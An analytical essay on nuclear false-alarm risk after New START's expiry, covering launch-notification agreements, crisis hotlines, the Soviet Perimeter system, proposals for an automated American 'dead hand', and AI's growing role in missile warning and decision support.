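New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026) explains that the United States and Russia lost the treaty's limits, along with the data exchanges and monitoring that had helped each avoid assuming the worst about the other. Covid had already halted inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The expiry ended the legal right to resume inspections. This is a practical loss for a treaty on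 alert levels, because New START's inspectors had experience of visiting the other side's missiles, and Albertson reports that much of the expertise in negotiating and carrying out such agreements has already gone.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not restore inspections or data exchanges. Trump at first called it a good idea, then rejected it on the day the treaty expired and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

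Knox had urged Trump to accept the offer while negotiators worked on a successor. Knox estimates that without limits, the United States could within a few years field about 3,500 strategic warheads, roughly double what it deploys now, and Russia about 2,800, roughly 1.6 times what it deploys now. The slowest and most dangerous American option would be to put more warheads on ICBMs. The United States cut each ICBM to a single warhead to make the silos less tempting targets.

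Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, welcomes the end of the limits. Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that an extension would have rewarded Russian violations and stopped the United States from adding the warheads it needs to deter Russia and China together. A study Schneider co-wrote estimated that the Minuteman force could grow from 400 to about 1,000 warheads. That increase would make launching on warning much harder to give up, because the United States would lose about 960 warheads instead of 384 if it waited during the two-warhead attack described earlier.

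Schneider also thinks it likely that Russia has secretly loaded extra warheads. The lack of inspections since 2020 gave Russia the opportunity but does not show that it did so, and Knox quotes the State Department's "high confidence" that Russia did not go far above the limits. Schneider's general doubts about verification carry more weight for alert levels than for warhead numbers, because a missing pin is easier to hide than an extra warhead. In 2010 a leading senator on the intelligence committee judged that the United States could not reliably verify even New START's warhead limit with inspections in place.

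Albertson would keep the inspections but drop or raise the numerical limits, because they are the most likely obstacle to a deal while the United States responds to China. The two sides would exchange data on their whole arsenals, and inspectors would visit warhead storage sites as well as missile bases. Albertson does not propose limits on alert levels, but a treaty that set them would need storage visits to confirm that third-tier warheads were where their owner claimed. Putin offered limits without inspections, which is nearly the reverse of Albertson's proposal. Russia would have to grant access it has refused for years, with no guarantee that the American force would stay the same size.

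### Votes, a failed conference and a summit

States without nuclear weapons have long pressed for lower alert levels at the United Nations. In 2007 New Zealand, Switzerland and several others introduced a General Assembly resolution on "decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems", which called for taking all nuclear weapons off high alert. They reintroduced it in later years, but it does not appear in the United Nations' *1C List of draft proposals at the 77th session* (2022) or among the drafts in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

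India has continued to put forward its resolution on "reducing nuclear danger", which also asks for de-alerting and de-targeting. The General Assembly's disarmament committee passed it by 120 votes to 49 in 2022, with 13 abstentions, and by 120 to 50 in 2024, with 12 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in 2024 by 124 to 50, with 11 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, and they do not seem to be changing governments' positions, since the committee vote was nearly the same in both years.

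The latest large vote was on a broader text, Japan's annual resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons, which the Assembly adopted on 3 December 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The previous year's version had called for the first time for negotiations among the three countries with the most nuclear weapons, Russia, the United States and China. Adnkronos' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2025) reports that Russia and China voted against that version in committee and the United States abstained.

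The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. These conferences work by consensus, so any one of the treaty's nearly 200 members can block the final document. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes continuing divisions over all three of the treaty's subjects: disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear energy.

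Campaigners have other priorities besides alert levels. At a December meeting of states that have banned nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) called for U.S.-Russian talks on a successor to New START and a freeze on the size of the major nuclear forces. It also asked the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT to hold technical talks on AI, but it did not call for taking missiles off prompt launch.

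On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

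The effect of such a statement depends on what governments do next. Fella and colleagues trace the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, to the 1985 summit. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT repeated the summit's statement in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

China did join the discussion at Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any arms control talks. The omission may reflect a change of policy or just a shorter statement. Trump told Fox News that morning that China was still asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. The last U.S.-Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and China declined to hold another because of American arms sales to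 Taiwan.

In February Woolf recommended a similar opening, in which the three leaders would agree on broad principles and expert groups would work on better communications, missile launch notifications and rules to prevent military accidents. The leaders have now agreed on principles. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would stay in contact at working level, but the joint statement set out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

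## Sharing warning data and announcing missile launches

Announcing a missile launch is a much smaller step for a state than lowering its alert level. The government tells other states before it tests a missile, and its weapons stay as ready as before. Such an announcement is a confidence-building measure, which is an exchange of information or an agreed procedure that makes states less likely to misread each other without limiting their weapons.

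If a missile rises from the area announced in a launch notice, on the announced day, and heads for the announced stretch of ocean, warning officers can treat it as a test. An attacker could try to disguise an attack as an announced test, but a notice of one launch would not explain hundreds of missiles. After a launch or a suspicious signal, shared warning data would let officers check whether another country's satellites and radars had detected the same thing.

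### What Washington and Moscow tell each other

In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to announce any planned missile launch that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. They also promised to immediately report unexplained missile incidents and interference with warning systems. Urgent messages would go over the Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. The agreement set no minimum notice period and did not cover long-range tests within a country's own territory.

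A 1988 agreement filled both gaps by requiring each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. The notice must include the planned date, launch area and impact area, and it stays valid for four days in case the launch is delayed. The companion *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

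These notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Russian defence ministry. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff keep the line open day and night and test it every two hours. The centres can also carry unscheduled messages. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, the United States used them to explain that it had raised its alert level because of the terrorist attacks and that this was "not directed at Russia".

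Both agreements have outlasted New START. After suspending that treaty in 2023, Russia said it was still sending launch notices, and it notified the United States before firing its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check that every launch is covered. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study for the Pacific Forum research institute, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) infer from the lack of accusations on either side that both countries have continued to comply since New START expired.

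### The joint centre that never opened

In 1998, three years after the Norwegian rocket alarm, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their countries' warning systems. A June 2000 memorandum provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would staff it around the clock. They would exchange the time and place of each launch their countries detected, the type of missile, its direction, and where and when it should land. The centre would start with the two countries' long-range missiles and expand in stages to shorter-range missiles and more launches by other states.

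A second agreement, in December 2000, would have added notices before and after missile and space launches, and warnings about spacecraft falling out of orbit.

Talks on carrying out the agreements stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration gave priority to missile defence. The United States and Russia also disagreed about funding, tax and liability for damage. Russia then refused to carry out the December agreement while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration kept negotiating, but the effort ended after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

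The centre would probably have been most useful for launches by third countries, about which neither side had much reason to lie. Russian officers would have had less reason to trust it in an alarm like the one in 1983, when Soviet satellites appeared to detect American missiles. American officers could have said that their sensors showed no launch, but they would have said the same if the United States were attacking. A continuous data feed is harder to fake than a telephone denial, so it might still have given Russian officers some reason to wait.

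### The Hague Code and the Russian-Chinese agreement

The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to 145 states. Members send an annual declaration about their missile programmes and announce missile and space launches in advance, giving the general class of rocket, the launch area, the planned time window and the direction. They post these documents on an online platform managed by Austria, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

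Russia stopped sending launch notices under the code in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel have not joined. Alberque and colleagues conclude that the code has not become a reliable global tool for reducing risk.

China nevertheless accepted a detailed agreement with Russia in 2009. Russia wanted one because most Chinese ICBM tests flew roughly towards its territory. The agreement covers space launches and ballistic missiles with ranges above 2,000 km, but only missiles fired in specified directions. China, for example, must announce those flying west, northwest, north or northeast. Each side may leave two covered launches a year unannounced, so China can keep some tests secret, but Russia cannot treat a missing notice as a sign of attack.

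| Agreement | What states announce | Minimum notice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Launches towards the other country; unexplained incidents | None set | In force, though the 1988 agreement covers more launches |
| U.S.-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | All ICBM and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches | 24 hours | Operating |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Launches that warning systems detect | Not applicable | Never opened |
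| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | None set | Operating, with uneven compliance |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Tests of most surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours | In force, with complaints of missed notices |
| Russian-Chinese agreement, 2009 | Space launches and longer-range missiles in certain directions | 24 hours | Extended to December 2030 |

### China's two Pacific tests

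Russia has separate launch-notification agreements with the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. China decides case by case whether to tell the United States about a missile test. China also has not joined the Hague Code, so it does not receive the launch notices that the United States sends to the code's members.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) report in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* that the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France received less than 24 hours' notice, but Japan's government said at the time that it had received none (Taipei Times, 2024). The Pentagon welcomed its notice and said it had asked China to give notice more regularly, according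 to Mothership's *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire* (2024).

In the next Pacific test, on 6 July 2026, a submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile about 7,000 km to waters between Kiribati and Tuvalu. China had also issued navigation warnings for a launch from the Bohai Sea that would have passed over Japan, but it did not take place.

A State Department official said that the United States received only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). Rodgers and colleagues report that Japan also got only hours of notice, while Australia got about 23 hours. In August an American representative claimed that no country had received more than two hours' notice, which conflicts with the Australian figure.

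Even two hours' notice of a launch is about four times an ICBM's flight time from China to the United States. That notice could be enough to prevent a false alarm if it reached the warning crews quickly. Longer notice would leave more time for delays and questions, and with a regular system, officials would know when and where to expect each notice.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches in a *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Foreign Ministry, 2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had not joined the Hague Code and was not bound by it. Li called the July notice a goodwill gesture and accused Washington of double standards, according to *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) from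 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The code itself sets no 24-hour deadline, as Liang (2026) points out in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. The 24-hour rule comes from the 1988 and 2009 agreements, and China accepted the 2009 one.

### A U.S.-Chinese agreement

The day before the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposed talks on a reciprocal agreement between the United States and China to announce ballistic missile tests. The summit declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, does not mention launch notices or hotlines.

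Alberque and colleagues also favour a bilateral agreement that builds on China's 2024 notice. They think Russia would almost certainly reject a trilateral one, because it insists that Britain and France join any nuclear arms control talks that go beyond Russia and the United States.

China has several possible reasons for refusing. American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch a test, and regular notices might reveal patterns in how China operates its mobile missiles. They would also draw attention to how often China tests. Alberque and colleagues add that China may fear that safer encounters would encourage the United States to take more risks in East Asia.

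Giving proper notice of launches would reduce China's secrecy, although Rodgers and colleagues say it has "no downsides" for China. Liang notes that China often conducts its long-range tests towards its own western territory without notice. An agreement limited to launches over the Pacific would require China to give up less secrecy, because it already issues public warnings to ships and aircraft for tests there. Such an agreement would resemble the 2009 agreement, which also covers only launches in certain directions.

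China may have more to gain from launch notices now than when it had few means of detecting American missiles. As it builds satellites and radars for an early-warning counterstrike, its officers will have to distinguish American tests from attacks. Notice of tests from Washington would help them do so and make China less likely to launch at the United States by mistake.

### Crisis hotlines

Countries give notice of a launch in advance, so they cannot give notice of an accidental one. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that crashed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. India did not use its military hotline to Pakistan to explain what had happened, and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later. The two countries' launch-notification agreement does not cover the BrahMos.

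The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice, except in an emergency. Many attempts to use these hotlines have failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over direct contact with the United States, according to Alberque and colleagues. Military leaders did speak over the defence link in 2018, and China initiated a call for the first time in 2019.

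In August 2022 China cut off defence contacts during a dispute over Taiwan. It refused nearly all senior military contact until Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and a call followed that December. Use of the link remained mixed in 2024, although a working group on crisis communications met that October. An emergency line offers little protection in a crisis if one side may stop answering it when relations deteriorate.

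Communication between the American military command in Europe and Russian commanders also stopped in 2021, and the American command restored it only in February 2026. The two countries' risk reduction centres kept operating throughout, perhaps because their staff exchange routine messages every day and can answer without a political decision.

### What notices can prevent

A launch notice has to reach the radar crew to prevent a false alarm. Before the Norwegian rocket alarm, Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that sending it through Russia's risk reduction centre would have prevented the alarm, since the centre is in the defence ministry. That would have removed one step, but someone would still have had to pass the message to the radar crew.

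The 1988 agreement would not have required a notice, because Norway is not a party and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor a submarine-launched missile. Notices also cannot prevent false alarms when nobody has launched anything, such as those caused by computer errors in 1979 and 1980 and by sunlit clouds in 1983.

Notices might have prevented two of the four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. The 1988 agreement might have prevented the one over a Soviet training launch, and the December 2000 agreement, which covered some falling spacecraft, might have prevented the one over a rocket body. Computer errors caused the other two. Shared data or a hotline call might have helped expose those errors, but only if American officers had trusted what Moscow told them.

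States agree to announce missile launches more readily than they accept limits on alert because announcements don't require them to give up weapons, admit inspectors or abandon the option to launch on warning. States also want to announce tests so that other countries don't mistake the missiles for an attack. In May 1988 American and Soviet negotiators took the launch-notification rules out of the draft START treaty and signed them as a separate agreement within weeks. START itself was not ready to sign until July 1991.

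## Systems that would retaliate automatically, and the argument for them

Launch notices and shared warning data can help a government see that nobody is attacking it. They don't address a leader's fear of dying in a "decapitation" strike, aimed at the leadership and its command posts, before ordering retaliation. That fear is a reason to launch on warning even if most of the country's missiles would survive an attack.

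Governments have tried to remove that reason by arranging for someone else to give the order. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack destroys the government. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The Soviet Union automated part of the job with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand.

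### How Perimeter works

The outline below follows Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The details of the sensors and the bunker come from Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* (RAND, 2016).

1. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the General Staff's duty officer sets up a call that probably includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their briefcase terminals, which lets a launch order pass through the system.
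2. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch, but only under certain conditions.
3. The post must confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded, and that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Sensors for light, radioactivity, seismic shock and air pressure supply the evidence of explosions.
4. An officer in a hardened bunker decides whether to launch, knowing little beyond what the sensors and the dead communication lines indicate.
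5. If the officer goes ahead, command missiles take off and radio the launch order directly to the missiles in their silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

Leaders who survive still decide whether to retaliate. Podvig notes that they might send the preliminary command fairly readily, because it is not an order to launch.

Like Winnefeld's delayed strike, Perimeter lets a leader act on a warning without starting a war. But Winnefeld's plan could cause a launch if a cancellation order didn't get through, whereas Perimeter requires both evidence of explosions and silence from the leadership before a launch.

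The Soviet Union tested the radio link on 13 November 1984. By Blair's account, a simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like ordinary tests.

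### How automatic it is

Blair described a much more automatic system than Podvig does. In his version, a small team at the radio station carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was "totally automated". The equipment itself would generate the launch order once it detected explosions and a break in communications.

Former Soviet officials also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted around the end of the Cold War. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said it had deployed one, for use only in crises.

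*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes the record of an interview with Viktor Surikov, who said he had designed the automatic trigger. He recalled that his superiors approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". Korobushin had told the interviewer months earlier that the system existed. The two men may have been talking about different things, since the command missiles could exist without an automatic trigger.

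A document from 1985 is more useful than these recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) published the passage. An official in his position would hardly have lobbied for a system the country already had. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated this way. Blair's account of a fully automatic system is therefore probably wrong, though it is still unknown how much freedom the bunker officer had.

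Less is known about Perimeter's current state. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational, and Podvig thinks Russian command procedures are basically the Soviet ones, though he allows that some may have changed. No public evidence shows that Perimeter uses AI. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) classes the Soviet system as hard-coded and rule-based, meaning it followed conditions its designers wrote down instead of learning patterns from data.

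### A substitute for launching on warning

A leader who trusts Perimeter can respond to a doubtful warning by sending the preliminary command and waiting. If the warning is false, there will be no explosions and the reserve post will have no authority to launch. The false alarms caused by test data in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980, sunlit clouds in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995 could not have met Perimeter's conditions for launch.

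Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, valued it for this reason. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose article the History News Network excerpts as *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. Barrett suggests that the most important audience was the Soviet generals, who might forgo striking first or launching on warning if they were confident that Perimeter would ensure retaliation. That would help explain why Moscow kept it secret. Thompson also writes, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves".

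Podvig's evidence fits this explanation. A Soviet commission in the late 1960s recommended riding out an attack before retaliating. A later document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 American targets. A force planned that way depends more on getting the launch order through than on firing early. But in Surikov's recollection, knowledgeable leaders doubted that the missiles and communications could survive an attack at all, and preferred to strike first.

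Perimeter protects the launch order but not the missiles, so a state that fears losing most of its silos still has a reason to fire before the warheads arrive. Russia has kept that option open. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 amendment extended this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

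### A new route to accidental war

Barrett describes how Perimeter could start a war by mistake. Russia would have to activate it in a crisis, the bunker would have to receive false evidence of an American attack, and the officer there would have to launch. Meteorites are one possible source of false evidence. In 1990, American satellites initially registered an asteroid's explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event. Larger asteroid explosions, with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT, occur in the atmosphere about once a year. But if these occur at random over the globe, the chance of one within 100 km of Moscow during a month-long crisis is about 1 in 200,000, and communications would also have to fail.

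A nuclear attack by someone other than the United States is more worrying, because one blast could both set off the sensors and cut communications. Barrett imagines terrorists exploding a nuclear weapon near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later. The officer in the bunker feels the Moscow blast, has lost contact with headquarters and knows nothing about Washington. An attack by a third country could look the same to the officer. Cyberattacks could also cut communications beforehand, leaving an explosion as the only condition not yet met.

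Whether Perimeter lowers the overall risk depends on how much less likely it makes leaders to launch on a warning. In the earlier illustration, the risk of a mistaken launch was 0.0015 a year, assuming a leader who believes an alarm launches half the time. If confidence in Perimeter cut that to one time in ten, the risk would fall to 0.0003. If Russia activated the system once a decade and the officer launched on false evidence half the time, Perimeter would remove more risk than it added as long as fewer than about 1 in 40 activations produced false evidence. If the launch were fully automatic, the limit would be about 1 in 80.

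These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that the system normally stays off and that a person remains in the bunker. Leaving it on in calm periods would add risk when there was little fear to relieve.

### Schelling's argument about commitment

The case for automatic retaliation so far has been that it lets leaders wait. Another argument, which goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, is that it makes threats more believable. An enemy may reasonably suspect that a threat to retaliate is a bluff, because retaliating will not bring back a country that has already been destroyed. A threat to use nuclear weapons first against a nuclear-armed enemy is even harder to believe, since the enemy can destroy the country that carries it out.

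Schelling's remedy was to give up the ability to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. Schelling also described the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately raises the risk of a war it would never choose to start.

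That risk need not be large. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the threat proves empty and loses *L* if the other side carries it out, which happens with probability *p*. Attacking pays on average only if:

*p < G ÷ (G + L)*

If retaliation would cause an attacker a loss 100 times its gain from attacking, a chance of retaliation of about 1% is enough to make attacking a bad bet. An enemy who only suspects that a machine will fire may therefore hold back. But the state making the threat also runs the risk that the machine will fire by mistake. If the chance of that were 1% in each crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over ten crises would be nearly 10%.

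Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen. Perimeter was secret, so it could not convince the United States that the Soviet Union was committed to retaliating. Belyakov seems to have understood this, because his proposal included "a notification to the adversary". The commitment is also weaker if an officer can refuse to launch, so the safeguards that make Perimeter less likely to start a war by mistake also make it a less effective threat. If both sides commit themselves to automatic retaliation, neither can back down to avoid a war.

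### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was leaving the United States too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the orders. Air University's republished version attributes this time pressure to hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military uses of AI, and warns that the existing command system may be too slow for a president to make a considered decision. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024).

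The name "dead hand" is misleading if the system would act on signs of an incoming attack. Perimeter is designed to launch only after it detects nuclear explosions. A system meant to compensate for shrinking warning time would have to launch before any explosions, which would make it an automated form of launch on warning. During the false alarm of November 1979, a system that relied only on NORAD's computer would have launched.

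O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz set out the general objections to automating nuclear use. The most basic is that such systems fail. Faulty flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes in 2010, and although the market recovered, a nuclear launch could not be undone. Hackers might trigger a launch or prevent one. With machine learning, operators may also be unable to tell how a system reached its answer, and developers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it with.

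Supporters can fairly reply that a president with a few minutes to decide is an unreliable safeguard too. But the United States needs automatic retaliation less than most nuclear states do. By the earlier estimate, about 485 warheads at sea would survive a surprise attack, so its main weakness is getting an order to them. More survivable command posts or Winnefeld's delayed strike would address that weakness and leave the decision with a person.

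### Whether automation makes threats work better

Schwartz and Horowitz studied what would happen if a state automated its nuclear threats to support an attack rather than to defend itself. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

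The researchers ran the experiment three times, twice with members of the public and once with members of parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read one version, but the MPs read both, in random order, because there were so few of them. For the second public sample, the researchers removed a line stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

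| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

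In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Between 42% and 47% still favoured military action, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly increase hostility to Russia's aims in the predicted ways, such as support for higher military spending.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. They thought Russia equally likely to fire in both versions, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that backing down to a machine would be easier to excuse. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The MPs also read the two versions side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

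Their August article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The study itself is more cautious, calling the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and saying the MPs' unchanged view of credibility suggests that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited". It advises states not to adopt such systems, but to prepare for adversaries who may be tempted to.

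A government that wants to frighten an opponent may find some unreliability in an AI launch system useful, because fear of an accident is also a reason to back down. The common assumption that no government would want such a system may therefore be wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives good reasons to think governments would not trust one: an enemy could manipulate its inputs, it would lack training data, and laws and agreements stand in the way. Those reasons matter most to a government that wants a reliable defence.

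The survey weakens the assumption but does not overturn it. It shows that automation might bring a benefit, but it did not cover whether any leader would accept the loss of control to get it. Soviet history is better evidence on that question, though it is mixed. A senior official pressed for full automation, and most of the evidence suggests that the leadership turned it down.

A leader might also claim to have such a system without building one. In the automated version of the experiment, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine was on, whereas a real opponent would have to judge whether the claim was true. A successful bluff would give the leader the benefit of the threat without the risk of a faulty machine, but the opponent might then put its own forces on higher alert.

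## AI that informs the decision: warning, analysis and advice

A state can reject automatic retaliation, leave the launch decision to its leader and still rely on AI for much of what the leader knows. By the time the president joins the emergency conference, software may have classified a signal as a missile, summarised the intelligence about it and drafted possible responses. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks this use of AI may be more dangerous than giving it direct authority over the weapons. He warns in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that AI could change what commanders believe and speed up their decisions. Supporters expect AI to expose false alarms and give leaders more time.

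### What is in use and what is planned

The clearest public statements about current use come from two commanders of U.S. Strategic Command, both quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In October 2024, the commander at the time said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026, the current commander, Admiral Correll, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. Correll's statement confirms that the command uses AI for analysis, but does not establish that AI assesses missile warnings or drafts launch options.

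Most of the other public evidence concerns development projects. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes two. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

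| Point in the chain | What AI could do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying a launch | Judge from speed, shape, altitude or heat whether an object is a missile | Semi-automated systems in use; machine-learning filter in development in 2024 |
| Combining sensors | Compare satellite and radar data, and spot a faulty sensor | Pentagon plans announced |
| Analysing intelligence | Summarise reports and flag unusual activity | Strategic Command says it uses AI to analyse data |
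| Drafting options | Compare responses and simulate their results | Correll has described such tools, without evidence that they produce nuclear options |
| Planning targets | Find launchers and match weapons to them | Used in conventional war; nuclear use is supposed |

The evidence from conventional warfare comes from the 2026 war against Iran, in which the U.S. military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

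Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from the hardware and software that support it. A leader may keep all the authority while AI takes over much of the supporting work.

### How AI could catch false alarms and save time

Software that identifies a false alarm immediately can keep it from reaching the president. Agahi describes several ways to do this. A system could compare the heat from a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, then check the result against other sensors. It could also look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that indicate a fault.

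Such methods would have been suited to identifying some of the false alarms described earlier. In June 1980 a faulty chip was randomly turning zeros into 2s, an error that diagnostic software should detect quickly. In 1983 a classifier trained on many images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the reflections that the Soviet filter let through. In 1995 software that matched radar tracks to launch notices could have shown the Russian radar crew the Norwegian notice, although an ordinary database could have done that too.

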